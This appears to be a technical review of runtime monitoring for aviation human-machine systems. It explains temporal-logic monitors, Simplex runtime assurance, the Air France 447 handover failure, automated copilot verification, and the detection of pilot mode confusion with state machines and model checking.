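# Runtime Monitoring of Human-Machine Systems: Representing What Operators Know, Believe and Trust

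## Runtime monitoring and what its specifications leave out

Runtime verification is the branch of computer science that checks systems while they run, using programs called runtime monitors. A monitor reads the record of a running system and checks whether it satisfies a written specification. Engineers use monitors in railways, cars, medical devices and aircraft. They are particularly relevant to aviation because aircraft are becoming more autonomous, with automation taking over tasks and decisions from pilots. This automation usually works alongside a pilot and sometimes hands a task, or the whole aircraft, back to them. The safety of a handover depends partly on what the pilot has noticed and expects to happen next. Monitor specifications cover altitudes, modes, sensor readings and deadlines, but rarely the pilot's awareness or expectations.

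Schirmer (2025), in *Specifying Monitors for Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, places runtime verification between two better-known methods, testing and formal verification. Testing takes little effort but covers only the scenarios that someone thought to try. Formal verification proves a property for every run of a model, but the proofs scale badly once the model includes the physics of flight. A monitor checks only the run in progress. This makes it attractive for components that learn, because nobody can fully predict their behaviour at certification.

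### Specification, trace, verdict

Goodloe's *Challenges in High-Assurance Runtime Verification* defines a monitor as something that takes a logical specification and a trace and decides whether the trace satisfies the specification. The trace is the time-ordered record of observed values, and the decision is the monitor's verdict.

A radio exchange shows the parts at work. Luvini, Longo and colleagues (2026), in *Formal, Executable and Explainable Runtime Monitoring of Spoken Air Traffic Control*, built a monitor for the conversations between air traffic controllers and pilots. In their running example a controller tells flight AZA545 to descend to flight level 120, roughly 12,000 feet, and the pilot has to read the instruction back. The trace has three entries: the instruction at 0 seconds, the readback at 8 seconds, and a surveillance report at 20 seconds that the aircraft is descending.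 The specification is:

always (instruction → eventually, within 30 seconds, readback)

The arrow means "if … then". International rules require the readback but set no deadline for it, so the designers chose the thirty-second limit. "Always" and "eventually" are operators of temporal logic, which extends ordinary logic to relate different moments of a trace. The rest of the subject also needs the operators "previously" and "since". *Runtime Verification under Split Past and Future* (Ulus, 2026) defines all four exactly.

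| Operator | True at time t when | On flight AZA545 |
|---|---|---|
| always φ | φ holds at t and at every later time | the readback rule applies throughout the flight |
| eventually φ | φ holds at t or at some later time | the pilot reads the instruction back |
| previously φ | there is a time step just before t, and φ holds there | one step ago the autopilot was in another mode, so the mode has just changed |
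| φ since ψ | ψ holds at t or held at some earlier time, and φ has held at every time after that, up to and including t | there has been no readback since the instruction |

"Always" and "eventually" refer to future observations, which a monitor does not yet have. Ulus points out that monitoring therefore favours past-time formulas, whose truth depends only on observations that have already arrived. In its past-time version, the readback rule requires that at no moment has the pilot been silent since an instruction given more than thirty seconds earlier. Such formulas are quick to evaluate, and Ulus's own software library needs tens to hundreds of nanoseconds per observation.

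The verdict can be true, false or inconclusive. Just after the instruction it is inconclusive, since the pilot still has time to answer. If the pilot doesn't answer within thirty seconds, it becomes false and stays false. It can become true only when the recording ends, because until then another instruction might go unanswered.

Without the deadline, no finite record could violate the rule, since the readback might always come later. Monitoring can guarantee only safety properties, which state that something bad does not happen. *Runtime Certification?* (Rushby, 2008) shows how a deadline turns a requirement that something eventually happens into a safety property. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying over Europe stopped because their tanks had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A monitor can enforce a rule that the pumps run at least once an hour, but not a rule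 that they eventually move fuel.

Luvini and colleagues tested their monitor on recorded traffic and on reconstructions of two accidents, not alongside a working controller. On three hours of recordings containing 12 violations, it detected 92 percent of them, and 79 percent of its alarms were correct. Other monitors have been tested in flight. Schirmer reports tests in which a monitor on board an unmanned aircraft watched the aircraft's geofence, the virtual boundary it must not cross.

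### The response and the Simplex pattern

When a verdict is false, the monitor can log the violation or sound an alarm, and in some designs it can also take control away from the component at fault. The standard design for taking control away is the Simplex architecture. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a design in which control may switch from an unverified advanced controller to a backup baseline controller to keep the system safe. Engineers call this approach runtime assurance. The aviation standard ASTM F3269-21 adopts it for unmanned aircraft that contain functions too complex to certify in the usual way.

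The hard part is switching early enough. Slagel, White and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance*, work this out for a drone that starts from rest and flies towards a wall at distance W, from which it must keep a distance D. The untrusted controller may accelerate at any rate up to A, and the trusted controller brakes at A. A drone at full acceleration must begin to brake by the halfway point, (W − D)/2. The monitor, however, takes a reading only every τ seconds, so it has to switch sooner, at a distance from the start of

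(A/2) · (√((W − D)/A) − τ)²

With 100 metres of usable room, an A of 4 metres per second squared and a reading every half second, the switching point moves back from 50 metres to 40.5. This result comes from a computer-assisted proof at design time. The proof works because a single equation can describe how the trusted component behaves when it brakes at A.

A handover to a pilot has the same structure as a Simplex switch, with a person in place of the trusted controller, but no comparable equation exists for the person. Wang and Pinto (2023), in *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, note that engineers can model machines because they design them, whereas a model of the operator has to account for psychological and social factors that are hard to describe formally.

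### Observability

A monitor can check a specification only if it can observe what the specification's terms refer to. Goodloe, who works at NASA's Langley Research Center, reports from experience that this requirement is often a significant obstacle and has sometimes stopped projects. For example, a monitor that checks whether two aircraft will stay far enough apart needs the planned manoeuvre from the software on board, the aircraft's position from its own sensors, and the other aircraft's position from a broadcast. If any of these is missing, engineers can add a sensor or change the format systems use to exchange data. If neither works, they rewrite the specification to use only the data they have.

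The way engineers capture the trace thus limits the properties they can specify. Goodloe, Scott and Perez list this point among the foundations of the field in *An Assured Open-Source Framework for Runtime Verification*. They also mention that engineers at NASA had asked for monitors to protect unmanned flights against unsafe mode changes. A mode change is easy to monitor because the mode is a variable in the software, but no variable records whether a pilot has noticed the change.

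Both of Goodloe's remedies have problems here. No sensor can measure a belief. An eye tracker records where the pilot looked, which is only evidence of noticing. Rewriting the specification around observable data, such as a button the pilot presses to acknowledge the new mode, produces a monitor that checks only whether the pilot pressed the button. Perhaps for this reason, the literature on monitoring has mostly been about the machine. Schirmer sorts the properties worth monitoring into five levels (the single item of equipment, the system, the aircraft, the mission and the rules of the whole operation), none of which covers the state of the person in charge. Rushby did propose in 2008 that software which diagnoses faults and plans a recovery should explicitly represent the information available to the operators, but the proposal came with no implementation.

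### Mental model, belief, knowledge, trust

Suppose the autopilot of AZA545 has two descent modes. In capture mode, it levels off at the flight level the crew has selected, here 120. In rate mode, it descends at a fixed rate until someone commands otherwise. During the descent, the autopilot changes from capture mode to rate mode, and a small label on the display changes too.

An operator's *mental model* is their picture of how the machine works, which they use to predict what it will do next. This pilot's model includes both modes and the fact that only capture mode ends in a level-off.

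A *belief* is what the operator takes to be true, and it may be false. A pilot who missed the label still believes that capture mode is active.

In logics of *knowledge*, a person can know only what is true. A pilot who read the label knows that rate mode is active, but nobody can know that capture mode is active, because it is not.

*Trust* is an attitude, the operator's expectation that the automation will do its task when something is at stake. A pilot who trusts the autopilot to level off may stop watching the altimeter. This observable behaviour is called *reliance*.

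The four are related but distinct. *A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems* (Moses and Shamo, 2013) describes a mental model as made up of knowledge and beliefs about a system's components and possible behaviours. Yet the pilot who missed the label has a correct mental model of the autopilot and a false belief about its current mode, so more training on how the modes work would not have helped.

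### Two flights with the same trace

On two hypothetical flights, the automation then hands responsibility for the descent to the pilot at flight level 135, with the autopilot still in rate mode. The positions, speeds and modes are the same second by second, and neither pilot touches a control between the mode change and the handover. One pilot has read the label and is ready to stop the descent at 120, so that handover is safe. The other handover is unsafe because the pilot has not read the label and waits for the autopilot to level off, letting the aircraft descend through its assigned level towards any traffic below.

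The machine traces of the two flights are identical up to the handover, so every formula a monitor can evaluate on them by then has the same truth value in both flights. The proof follows the structure of the formula. A basic statement such as "rate mode is active" depends on recorded values, which are the same in both traces. Combining statements with "and", "or" and "not" preserves the agreement. "Previously" and "since" refer to earlier moments, where the traces also agree. "Always" and "eventually" can distinguish the flights only once the traces diverge, which happens after the handover, when one aircraft levels off and the other does not. A monitor restricted to machine variables must therefore permit both handovers or block both.

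The same situation appears in abstract form in the theory of fault diagnosis. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, describes a system in which an error may occur at some step, but the observer receives the same signal at every step whether or not it does, so no observer can ever conclude that the error occurred. In another of Bollig's systems, the error eventually produces a visible signal, but the delay has no upper limit. Bollig, Függer and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Alternation-Free Epistemic Metric Temporal Logic with Past*, state that, in general, an alarm that is never false and always comes within D steps of a fault exists only if, by that time, every execution compatible with the observations contains a fault. The two flights don't meet this condition when the alarm is needed, because everything the monitor has received by then is also compatible with a flight whose pilot is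 attentive.

The monitor could block both handovers until the pilot confirms the mode, which is a sensible precaution when there is time. Sometimes there is no time, or no other controller to keep flying in the meantime, as when the autopilot of Air France 447 disconnected over the Atlantic in 2009. Confirmation also works only by adding a record of a button press or a spoken phrase to the trace. The monitor of Luvini and colleagues has the same limit, since its vocabulary includes a predicate *Says* for what controllers and pilots say but none for what they believe. A pilot can read back "flight level 120" correctly and still be wrong about whether the autopilot will stop there.

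The argument proves that monitoring the pilot's side requires a trace that contains some evidence about the pilot and a specification that can refer to what that evidence indicates. It does not prove that such monitoring is impossible.

### Probability and operators for mental states

Specification languages have gained two additions that are relevant to this problem and easily confused. Probability lets a specification account for uncertainty, since the monitor cannot read the pilot's state directly and has to work with an estimate. Operators for mental states, which logicians interpret using possible worlds, let a formula be about what the pilot believes or knows. Three requirements for AZA545 show the difference.

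1. The probability that the aircraft descends below flight level 120 in the next two minutes is under 1 percent.
2. The pilot believes that rate mode is active.
3. The probability that the pilot believes that rate mode is active is at least 95 percent.

The first requirement includes a probability but doesn't refer to the pilot. *Predictive Runtime Assurance for Autonomous Systems* describes this kind of monitoring, which predicts a drone's future positions from its past ones and computes the chance that it enters an unsafe region. The second requirement is about what the pilot knows or believes, without a probability. *Formal analysis of pilot error using agent safety logic* uses one logic for knowledge and another for belief to analyze a common class of pilot errors, but it does so on paper rather than in a monitor. The third requirement needs a logic that combines probability with the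 pilot's knowledge or belief. Such logics exist, and Feng, in *Quantitative Verification for Human-CPS*, points to one, PRTL*, for reasoning about trust. The order in which probability and belief are combined also matters, because "the pilot thinks it 95 percent likely that rate mode is active" describes the pilot's uncertainty, while the third requirement describes the monitor's.

Neither addition is enough by itself to distinguish the two flights. If one pilot in ten overlooks such a label, a monitor with only the machine trace will put the probability of a correct belief at 90 percent in both flights, which is a fair estimate but doesn't distinguish them. A belief operator lets a designer write the right requirement, but without data about the pilot, its verdict will stay inconclusive. Distinguishing the flights requires an observation that differs between them, such as a glance at the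 label, and a model that connects the glance to the belief. How well such estimates work is an empirical question.

The word "knowledge" also causes confusion. Bollig's knowledge operator expresses what follows from an outside observer's data. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (Ferguson, Logan and Standefer, 2026) adds an operator read as "determines" to temporal logic, to reason about what a monitor can establish when messages arrive late, damaged or not at all. Both operators concern what the monitor can work out, so a formula that uses them may contain nothing about the pilot.

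In *Use of Simulated Mental Models and Real-time Planning for Human-Robot Interaction*, Swaminathan, Ren and colleagues describe a program that keeps its estimate of the operator's mental model separate from the actual state of the world and the robot's plans. It compares the two and uses the difference to trigger updates to the operator. They have deployed the program in simulation.

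## What a safe handover to a pilot requires

Early on 1 June 2009, the autopilot of an Air France Airbus A330 disconnected over the Atlantic, leaving the two copilots in the cockpit to fly the aircraft. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes later, killing all 228 people on board. An alarm had sounded and one of the pilots had taken the controls at once, as the system's designers intended. But the pilots failed to understand the situation, and the final report of the BEA, France's accident investigation authority, reconstructs that failure almost second by second.

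### Air France 447

The flight was cruising at 35,000 feet when ice crystals probably blocked its Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed from the pressure of oncoming air. The captain had left for a rest about eight minutes earlier. The flying pilot, in the right-hand seat, handled the controls, while the monitoring pilot, in the left-hand seat, checked the instruments and dealt with failures.

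Because the measured speeds no longer agreed, the flight computers also switched from "normal law" to "alternate law", which changed how they interpreted the pilot's inputs. Alternate law lacks the protection in normal law that stops a pilot from raising the nose so far that the aircraft stalls. A stall happens when the angle between the wing and the oncoming air (the angle of attack) becomes too large for the wing to keep its lift, and a pilot recovers from it by lowering the nose.

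| Time | Aircraft and controls | What the crew could perceive |
|---|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | The autopilot and then the automatic thrust disconnect. The flying pilot takes over and pulls the nose up. | A light and an alarm for the autopilot; a brief stall warning; on the left display, a speed that drops from about 275 to 60 knots |
| 2:10:16 | The nose rises to 11 degrees and the aircraft climbs. | A changing list of failure messages, including the switch to alternate law, which the monitoring pilot reads out |
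| 2:10:36 | The aircraft is near 37,000 feet and still climbing. | A correct speed again on the left display, 223 knots; a wrong one on the standby instrument |
| 2:10:51 | The flying pilot selects full thrust and keeps pulling. The aircraft peaks at about 38,000 feet. | A stall warning that lasts 54 seconds; shaking; guidance bars that call for a climb |
| 2:11:42 | The captain returns. The aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet per minute. | No valid speeds; silence from the stall warning, although the stall continues |
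| 2:14:28 | The aircraft hits the sea. | Ground proximity warnings during the last eleven seconds |

The computers had detected that the airspeeds disagreed, but the crew got no message about it. The screen listed only the consequences and a maximum speed, without a minimum.

The stall warning also became misleading. It depends on the measured angle of attack, which the computers reject when the measured speed is below 60 knots. The warning therefore stopped deep in the stall and started again when the nose came down a little. At least twice, the flying pilot reacted by pulling up, which silenced it.

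The BEA concludes that the crew never understood that they were stalling. It is less certain why, and offers several possible explanations. One is that the pilots may not have identified the stall warning. Neither of them ever mentioned it, and an altitude alert had been sounding for 34 of the 46 seconds before the stall warning began.

Alternatively, the flying pilot may have believed that the aircraft was going too fast. He reduced thrust just before the long warning, and 51 seconds into it he said "I have the impression we have speed" and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. But in between he selected full thrust, which fits an attempt to escape a stall. He may also have held the common belief that this aircraft cannot stall, which is true only in normal law. His colleague had called out the change to alternate law, but he may not have taken it in.

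The guidance bars, which show the pilot where to point the nose, are another possible explanation. They had disappeared and come back in a different mode, which commanded a climb of 1,400 feet per minute. Neither pilot called out the new mode. The BEA thinks the flying pilot probably followed the bars, believing they would hold the cruising level. That would be the same kind of mode confusion as on the hypothetical flight AZA545, whose pilot missed the label.

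The investigators could not settle these questions, partly because the flight recorder stored too little data. It stored the speed shown on the left display, but not the speed shown on the right one, in front of the flying pilot, or the position of the guidance bars. The BEA recommended recording both and adding a camera to film the instrument panel. The footage would show what a pilot could have seen, but not whether the pilot noticed it.

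### Conditions for a handover

The accident suggests five conditions that a handover has to meet. Four of them are wholly or mostly about the pilot.

| Condition | Whom it concerns | Evidence that a trace could contain | On Flight 447 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pilot is present and able to fly | Pilot | Answers to checks, measurements of alertness, training records | Two licensed pilots, neither with in-flight training in manual flying at high altitude |
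| The pilot has noticed the transfer | Pilot | A call or a control input just after the alarm | Met within seconds |
| The pilot has the right picture of the current mode | Pilot, compared with the machine | The mode itself, and indirect signs of the pilot's belief | Not met, as far as the BEA could reconstruct |
| There is enough time | Machine and pilot | Speed, height and margins; known reaction times | Less than a minute before the aircraft left its flight envelope |
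| The pilot accepts the task | Pilot | A spoken phrase or a button press | "I have the controls", which the other pilot acknowledged |

A monitor that checked only for a pilot in the seat, a prompt reaction and a spoken acceptance would have approved the handover on Flight 447. Those are the conditions that leave clear evidence in a trace. However, the BEA considers it likely that the crew at first noticed the loss of the autopilot but not the loss of automatic thrust or the change of flight control law.

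A safe handover also requires the pilot's acceptance to last. At 2:11:37 the monitoring pilot announced "controls to the left" and took over, and the flying pilot took control back almost immediately without a word. Two minutes later both were moving their sidesticks at the same time. A check at the moment of transfer would miss this, so the specification also has to define who holds the task at every later moment.

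The pilot must have enough time to notice, understand and act before recovery becomes impossible. After the autopilot disconnects, the time available depends on what the pilot does, and so on how the pilot understands the situation. On Flight 447 the crew took about ten seconds to identify a problem with the airspeed. The recommended response was to hold pitch and thrust constant, and the aircraft would have stayed close to level flight if nobody had pulled the nose up, but the flying pilot's inputs used up the time left for recovery.

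### Requirements from crew resource management

Two-pilot crews already have rules for passing tasks to each other. Crew resource management, a teamwork approach to flight safety recommended since the crash of United flight 173 in 1978, covers situational awareness, communication and the allocation of responsibilities. Alves, Bhatt and colleagues (2018) used it in *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems* to work out what a machine would have to do in place of one of the two pilots. NASA funded the project, ARIAS, and engineers at Honeywell and the research institute SRI International carried it out.

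The researchers based their requirements on what human crews do. They went through cruise, approach and an emergency landing with a pilot experienced in two-pilot corporate jets. For each task, they noted which pilot performs it, what triggers it, what information it needs and what should result. They turned these notes into lists of requirements and wrote some of them in a restricted form of English that software can translate into logic. For example, if the flying pilot orders the speed brakes at too high an airspeed, the machine must hold off on deploying them, explain why and ask whether the pilot is sure.

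Several requirements concern the pilot's state. The system has to check the crew's "liveliness", look for unusual actions and collect biometric data where appropriate. If the pilot doesn't answer within a set time, it has to make its alerts more urgent. If it must assume that the pilot is lost, it announces that it is taking control and informs air traffic control. The lists give the time limits only as "XX", so a designer would still have to determine them.

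Alves and colleagues also give a rule for acceptance, which they consider suitable for monitoring:

always (the machine has accepted the flying or the pilot has accepted the flying)

This rules out a gap in responsibility but not an overlap like the one on Flight 447. Ruling out an overlap would need a further clause that forbids both from holding the task at once.

The lists require the system to communicate its current state and plans, but none requires it to establish what the pilot believes. Elsewhere, Alves and colleagues write that a system may have to understand the pilot's own idea of where the aircraft is and how it got there. In an appendix that models Flight 447 with the pilot's beliefs as variables, they call for more research of this kind. Explaining the machine's reasoning may not be enough, because pilots sometimes hold on to a wrong assessment against all the evidence. They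 cite Air India flight 855, which crashed in 1978 although other crew members had tried to correct the pilot. They think only simulation, experiment and experience can validate this sort of dialogue between pilot and machine.

ARIAS was a design study and ran no monitor on an aircraft. Its most consequential argument concerns certification. For many systems, such as autopilots, today's safety analysis assumes that disconnecting the automation and returning control to the pilot is safe, and it mostly doesn't examine what happens next. Flight 447 had already cast doubt on this assumption with two pilots in the cockpit. The assumption is harder to defend with a single pilot, who may be fighting a fire or troubleshooting when the automation disconnects.

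Alves and colleagues therefore want automation that never disconnects. Engineers have to prove that an autopilot replacing a crew member will keep working, whereas one that can disconnect only has to fail in a recognisable way. The period of exposure also grows, from perhaps the few minutes of a landing to the entire flight. Regulators could not certify the automation for some situations. Without airspeed data, for example, an automated copilot could offer to hold pitch and thrust constant, perhaps using old air data and current ground speed, but nobody could guarantee that this is safe.

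They propose relaxed certification rules for such emergencies but see two difficulties. Manufacturers might use the rules to avoid hard cases that deserve full certification, and the system might enter its emergency mode when it shouldn't. To address the second difficulty, they propose an independent monitor that compares both the machine and the pilot with a simple model of safe flight.

### An automated copilot for urban air mobility

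In a later project, also supported by NASA, Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues built and partly verified such a copilot for urban air mobility, meaning short passenger flights over cities (*Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams*, 2021). They took two principles from crew resource management. A crew member who passes on information waits for an acknowledgement, and the pilot in command listens to the others but has the final say.

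In the *unreliable sensor* scenario, tall buildings disturb the GPS. The copilot detects that the GPS position differs from those given by the lidar (a laser sensor) and the inertial unit (which tracks the aircraft's own motion). It reports this to the pilot, who agrees or disagrees that the GPS is unreliable.

In the *aborted landing* scenario, the pilot sees a damaged vehicle on the landing pad and calls off the landing. The copilot reminds the pilot of the faulty GPS, calculates routes to other sites and presents the best one with the reasons for choosing it. The pilot accepts it or asks for alternatives.

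The team's architecture model has components for the pilot, the copilot, the three position sensors and a sensor that detects weight on the wheels. The pilot and copilot each have a contract, which is a set of guarantees about their outputs. A program checks whether the contracts together imply the properties the whole team should have. This avoids analysing every detail of the system at once.

Under the copilot's contract, a sensor counts as reliable if its position is within set horizontal and vertical distances of at least one other sensor's position. The copilot changes the active sensor only if a reliable alternative is available and the pilot agrees that the active sensor is unreliable. From the contracts, Bhattacharyya and colleagues proved nine properties. Three state that no sensor can be the only reliable one, which holds because if the GPS is close to the lidar, for example, the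 lidar is also close to the GPS. Others state that the recommended sensor becomes active if the pilot agrees with the copilot, and that the active sensor stays the same if the pilot disagrees. Another states that an unreliable sensor can be active only if the pilot disagreed, the sensor failed at the current time step, or no reliable sensor was available one step earlier.

The pilot is in the model too, as a component with a contract of its own. In the notation of temporal logic, its guarantee for each sensor is

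always ((previously alert) ↔ (agree or disagree))

where ↔ means "exactly when". The modelled pilot answers every alert one step later and never answers without one. Property number one on the list, that the operator responds to alerts, is therefore close to a restatement of the assumption. Presence, noticing and prompt reaction are all built in, and Bhattacharyya and colleagues left late and missing answers to future work.

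The contract allows the pilot to give any answer. This makes the proof more general, since it covers a pilot who is wrong, but it also limits the proof's value. If the pilot mistakenly insists that the GPS is fine, the aircraft continues to navigate by a faulty sensor and all nine properties still hold. They establish that the copilot respects the pilot's decision, whether or not the pilot understands the situation.

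Proving the contracts consistent with the team's properties doesn't prove that the copilot's software meets its contract. The software consists of rules in Soar, a system for modelling human-like reasoning, and Bhattacharyya and colleagues ran it in a flight simulator. They also translated the rules into a form that an automatic checker can analyse, and ran 50 queries across the two scenarios. The whole process exposed nine errors. In one, the copilot's rules contained no response to the pilot's agreement or disagreement. In another, the copilot didn't check that the replacement sensor was reliable before recommending it. The architecture model also refers to a "recommended sensor", a concept the software lacks, so some of the proved requirements apply to the software only in intent.

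### Gaps in the evidence about pilots

*Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines* (Neogi, Graydon and colleagues, 2025) reviewed this project and two others. By then, the copilot's developers had analysed component faults and added a function that learns when a pilot wants alerts. The function settled after about 35 of 50 training trials, but the trials used scripted answers instead of a real pilot.

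The review describes a mismatch in which one party has the authority to act and another is responsible for the outcome. The responsible party then has the additional task of monitoring the other. An air taxi that switches to a hover mode by itself below a certain speed creates this task for its pilot. People are not necessarily bad at monitoring, and the design of the task matters. Neogi and colleagues point out that Paul Fitts's 1951 report, which is usually cited as evidence that people are bad at it, called them poor *passive* monitors.

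A simulation at Pennsylvania State University tested how well cross-checking works across a team. It covered a day of drone deliveries, with 60 flights by five vehicles. One vehicle had a degraded battery that could leave it without enough energy for its flight. No arrangement of the cross-checks detected the problem perfectly, and accuracy depended on who had which information and when they checked. The checks also added to everyone's workload. In practice, a missed check usually goes unnoticed when nothing is wrong, so crew resource management makes checking an explicit duty.

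Engineers assessing hazards can count on the pilot to deal with a failure only if the pilot has the time, awareness and skill to do so. Neogi and colleagues doubt that these conditions will hold in some new aircraft. If the system that controls the individual rotors of an eight-rotor air taxi fails, it is unclear what, if anything, a pilot could do. Industry also lacks an agreed method for testing assumptions about how crews will respond. A committee of the standards body SAE began drafting guidance after the Boeing 737 MAX accidents.

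There is also little data on how pilots intervene successfully. In a set of major incidents that pilots kept from becoming catastrophes, equipment had malfunctioned in 55 percent, and in over 45 percent of those cases no checklist or procedure existed for the malfunction. Pilots are thus most valuable in situations that nobody described beforehand. These are also the situations in which it is hardest to specify in advance what the pilot needs to understand for a safe handover.

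### Where reduced crews stand

Flying alone is common in private and military aviation (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025, *D-8 Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs*), but it would be new in commercial air transport. European rules require two pilots at the controls of large airliners. In *ToR RMT.0739 Issue 1*, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out to allow "extended minimum-crew operations", in which one pilot flies for long stretches of the cruise while the other rests. Flights with a single pilot from start to finish were a possible later step.

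EASA has since concluded from its own research project that, with current cockpits, equivalent safety between extended minimum-crew and two-pilot operations "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated". AIN's *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations* reported the conclusion in June 2025. Four of EASA's five areas of concern bear on whether the pilot is present and able: incapacitation, fatigue, physiological needs, and sleep inertia, the grogginess that follows waking. On Flight 447, the resting captain returned about 50 seconds after he was first called, and he then had to make sense of a situation whose beginning he had missed.

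The remaining concern is the loss of cross-checks between pilots. Flight 447 shows their value despite its outcome, because the monitoring pilot noticed the climb and told the flying pilot several times to descend. The BEA judged that these instructions were imprecise but would have been sufficient in the short term if the flying pilot had followed them fully.

EASA now plans to develop "smart cockpit" technology, including systems that monitor the crew's alertness and detect incapacitation, and to use it first with two pilots. The agency will consider smaller crews only if the technology proves beneficial there. Goytia (2025), in *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*, reports that the decision on reduced crews was originally due in 2027. In late 2026, reduced-crew airline flights in Europe are still a research question.

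## Mental models as state machines

A safe handover requires the operator to know which mode the automation is in, and this is one of the hardest conditions to check from a trace. Around 2000, researchers at NASA, SRI International and the Technion in Israel began to represent the operator's understanding of the mode as a state machine, so that a program could compare it with the automation.

A state machine consists of a set of states and rules that give the next state for each event. The format suits autopilots. Degani and Heymann report in *Pilot-Autopilot Interaction* that more than 80 percent of the code in a modern automatic flight control system consists of logical statements, such as "if the pilot pushes this button in cruise mode, change to descent mode". The rest is continuous equations. A pilot's mental model contains expectations of much the same form, such as the expectation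 that pushing the button will start a descent.

### Two machines and a display

Heymann and Degani's *On abstractions and simplifications in the design of human-automation interfaces* bases the comparison on four elements. The *machine* is the automation, which changes state both on the user's commands and by itself. The *task* divides the machine's states into classes that the user has to tell apart. For example, a pilot has to know whether the aircraft will level off, but not which internal calculation the autopilot is performing. The *interface* is the controls and the display. The *user model* is a second, usually smaller state machine that describes the automation as manuals and training present it.

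The display links the two machines, because the user model can react only to what the user can see. The comparison has four steps:

1. Start both machines in their initial states.
2. Take each event that can happen next. If the display shows it, both machines move. If the display shows only that one of a group of events has happened, the automation moves on the exact event and the user model on the group's common label. If the display shows nothing, only the automation moves.
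3. Check the new pair of states for a mismatch.
4. Repeat from every new pair until no more appear.

Both machines are finite, so the procedure ends, and by then it has covered every possible sequence of events.

Heymann and Degani look for two kinds of mismatch. In an *error state*, the automation is in one class and the user model indicates another, so the user's prediction is wrong. In a *blocking state*, the automation can make a displayed transition that the user model omits, so the user may see a change that should be impossible. Conversely, the user may expect a transition that the automation cannot make. For instance, a pilot might press a button to cancel a manoeuvre and find that it continues.

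### The altitude incident

Degani and Heymann analysed an incident that a crew had reported to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. The aircraft was climbing to 27,000 feet and had reached 26,500 when air traffic control told the crew to descend to 24,000. The first officer selected 24,000 on the control panel. By then the autopilot had begun to level off, in a mode called Capture. The aircraft kept climbing at about 300 feet per minute, so slowly that neither pilot noticed. It was at 28,500 feet when the controller asked for its altitude.

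Normally, the pilot selects an altitude and engages a climb mode such as Vertical Speed. Somewhere below the selected altitude, the autopilot changes to Capture and flies a curve into level flight. Where it changes depends on the climb rate, altitude and acceleration.

Degani and Heymann explain the fault with rounder numbers. An aircraft climbs from 5,000 feet towards 9,000, and Capture begins at 7,000. At 8,500 feet, the crew receives clearance to a lower altitude. If the pilot selects 8,000, the aircraft descends and captures that altitude, but if the pilot selects 6,000, it continues to climb with no altitude at which to stop. The outcome depends on whether the new altitude is above or below 7,000 feet, where Capture began.

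Four modes are enough to reproduce this: climb with a limit, capture, level flight and climb without a limit. According to Degani and Heymann, neither the manual nor the training mentioned the rule about where capture began. Suppose, then, that the pilot's model has only the first three modes and the pilot expects the autopilot to capture any newly selected altitude.

| Event | Autopilot | Pilot's model | Match? |
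|---|---|---|---|
| At 5,000 feet, the pilot selects 9,000 and engages Vertical Speed | Climb with a limit at 9,000 | Climb with a limit at 9,000 | Yes |
| At 7,000 feet, the autopilot changes mode | Capture of 9,000 | Capture of 9,000 | Yes |
| At 8,500 feet, the pilot selects 8,000 | Capture of 8,000 | Capture of 8,000 | Yes |
| *Or:* at 8,500 feet, the pilot selects 6,000 | Climb without a limit | Capture of 6,000 | No: error state |

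A better manual would not solve the problem, because even a pilot who learns the rule and adds the fourth mode to the model can't apply the rule without knowing the altitude at which Capture began. The display doesn't show this altitude in advance or keep it afterwards, so the pilot would have to notice the automatic mode change as it happens and read the altimeter at that moment.

Heymann and Degani require a correct user model to indicate, after any sequence of displayed events, a class that contains every state the automation could be in. With this display, the same sequence can end in a capture or in an unlimited climb, so no user model can meet the requirement. The reasoning is the same as for the two flights with identical traces, except that here the pilot is the observer who lacks the data.

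Degani and Heymann therefore want the display to show either the altitude at which Capture began or whether the aircraft will level off. The alternative is to redesign the autopilot. They did their analysis after the incident, using a simulator to build and validate their model of the autopilot.

### Searching for mode confusions

*Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) automates such a comparison with model checking, in which a program explores every state that a system can reach. Its example comes from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in simulators. One crew was climbing to 5,000 feet but overshot and levelled off at about 5,500. The captain said, "Oops, it didn't arm," but the altitude capture had armed, and the autopilot had then disarmed it.

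On this autopilot, arming the capture limits the climb. Close to the selected altitude, the autopilot enters a capture mode, which levels the aircraft off, and disarms the original setting. If the pilot then selects another climb mode, the capture mode ends and nothing limits the climb. The only sign of this vulnerable state is a small window that changes from "ALT" to blank.

Rushby's model of the autopilot has two variables, the vertical mode (vertical speed, airspeed, capture or hold) and whether capture is armed. The mental model has only one, whether the pilot expects the aircraft to level off. This expectation begins when the pilot arms the capture and ends when the pilot disarms it or the aircraft reaches the altitude. The two machines are consistent if

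expects level-off ↔ (capture armed or mode = capture)

The program Murφ tries the events in different orders until this formula becomes false or the program has examined every reachable state. It took 0.24 seconds to find the sequence from the simulator, in which the pilot arms the capture, the aircraft comes near the altitude, and the pilot selects vertical speed.

The search was more useful for checking the repair. Nancy Leveson and Everett Palmer had already found the flaw by hand and suggested that the capture stay armed until the aircraft reaches its altitude. A search of the repaired design with Murφ showed that selecting altitude hold would disarm the capture while the pilot still expected it to be armed. After Rushby corrected this, another search showed that pressing the arming button again during the capture would disarm the setting without stopping the manoeuvre. Rushby then disabled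 the button during the capture, and the search ended after seven states without a mismatch.

That result depends on Rushby's code disabling the button in the mental model as well, so that the modelled pilot knows pressing it has no effect. A pilot who didn't know this would expect pressing it to cancel the level-off, which is a transition the autopilot cannot make.

Rushby also modelled a forgetful pilot by adding an event that can reverse the pilot's expectation at any moment. This produced many mismatches. Rushby then added a light that is on exactly when the capture is armed, and had the modelled pilot reset the expectation from the light before every action. The two machines then matched after every pilot action. Rushby considers this sufficient, because the pilot needs the right expectation when predicting the effect of an action.

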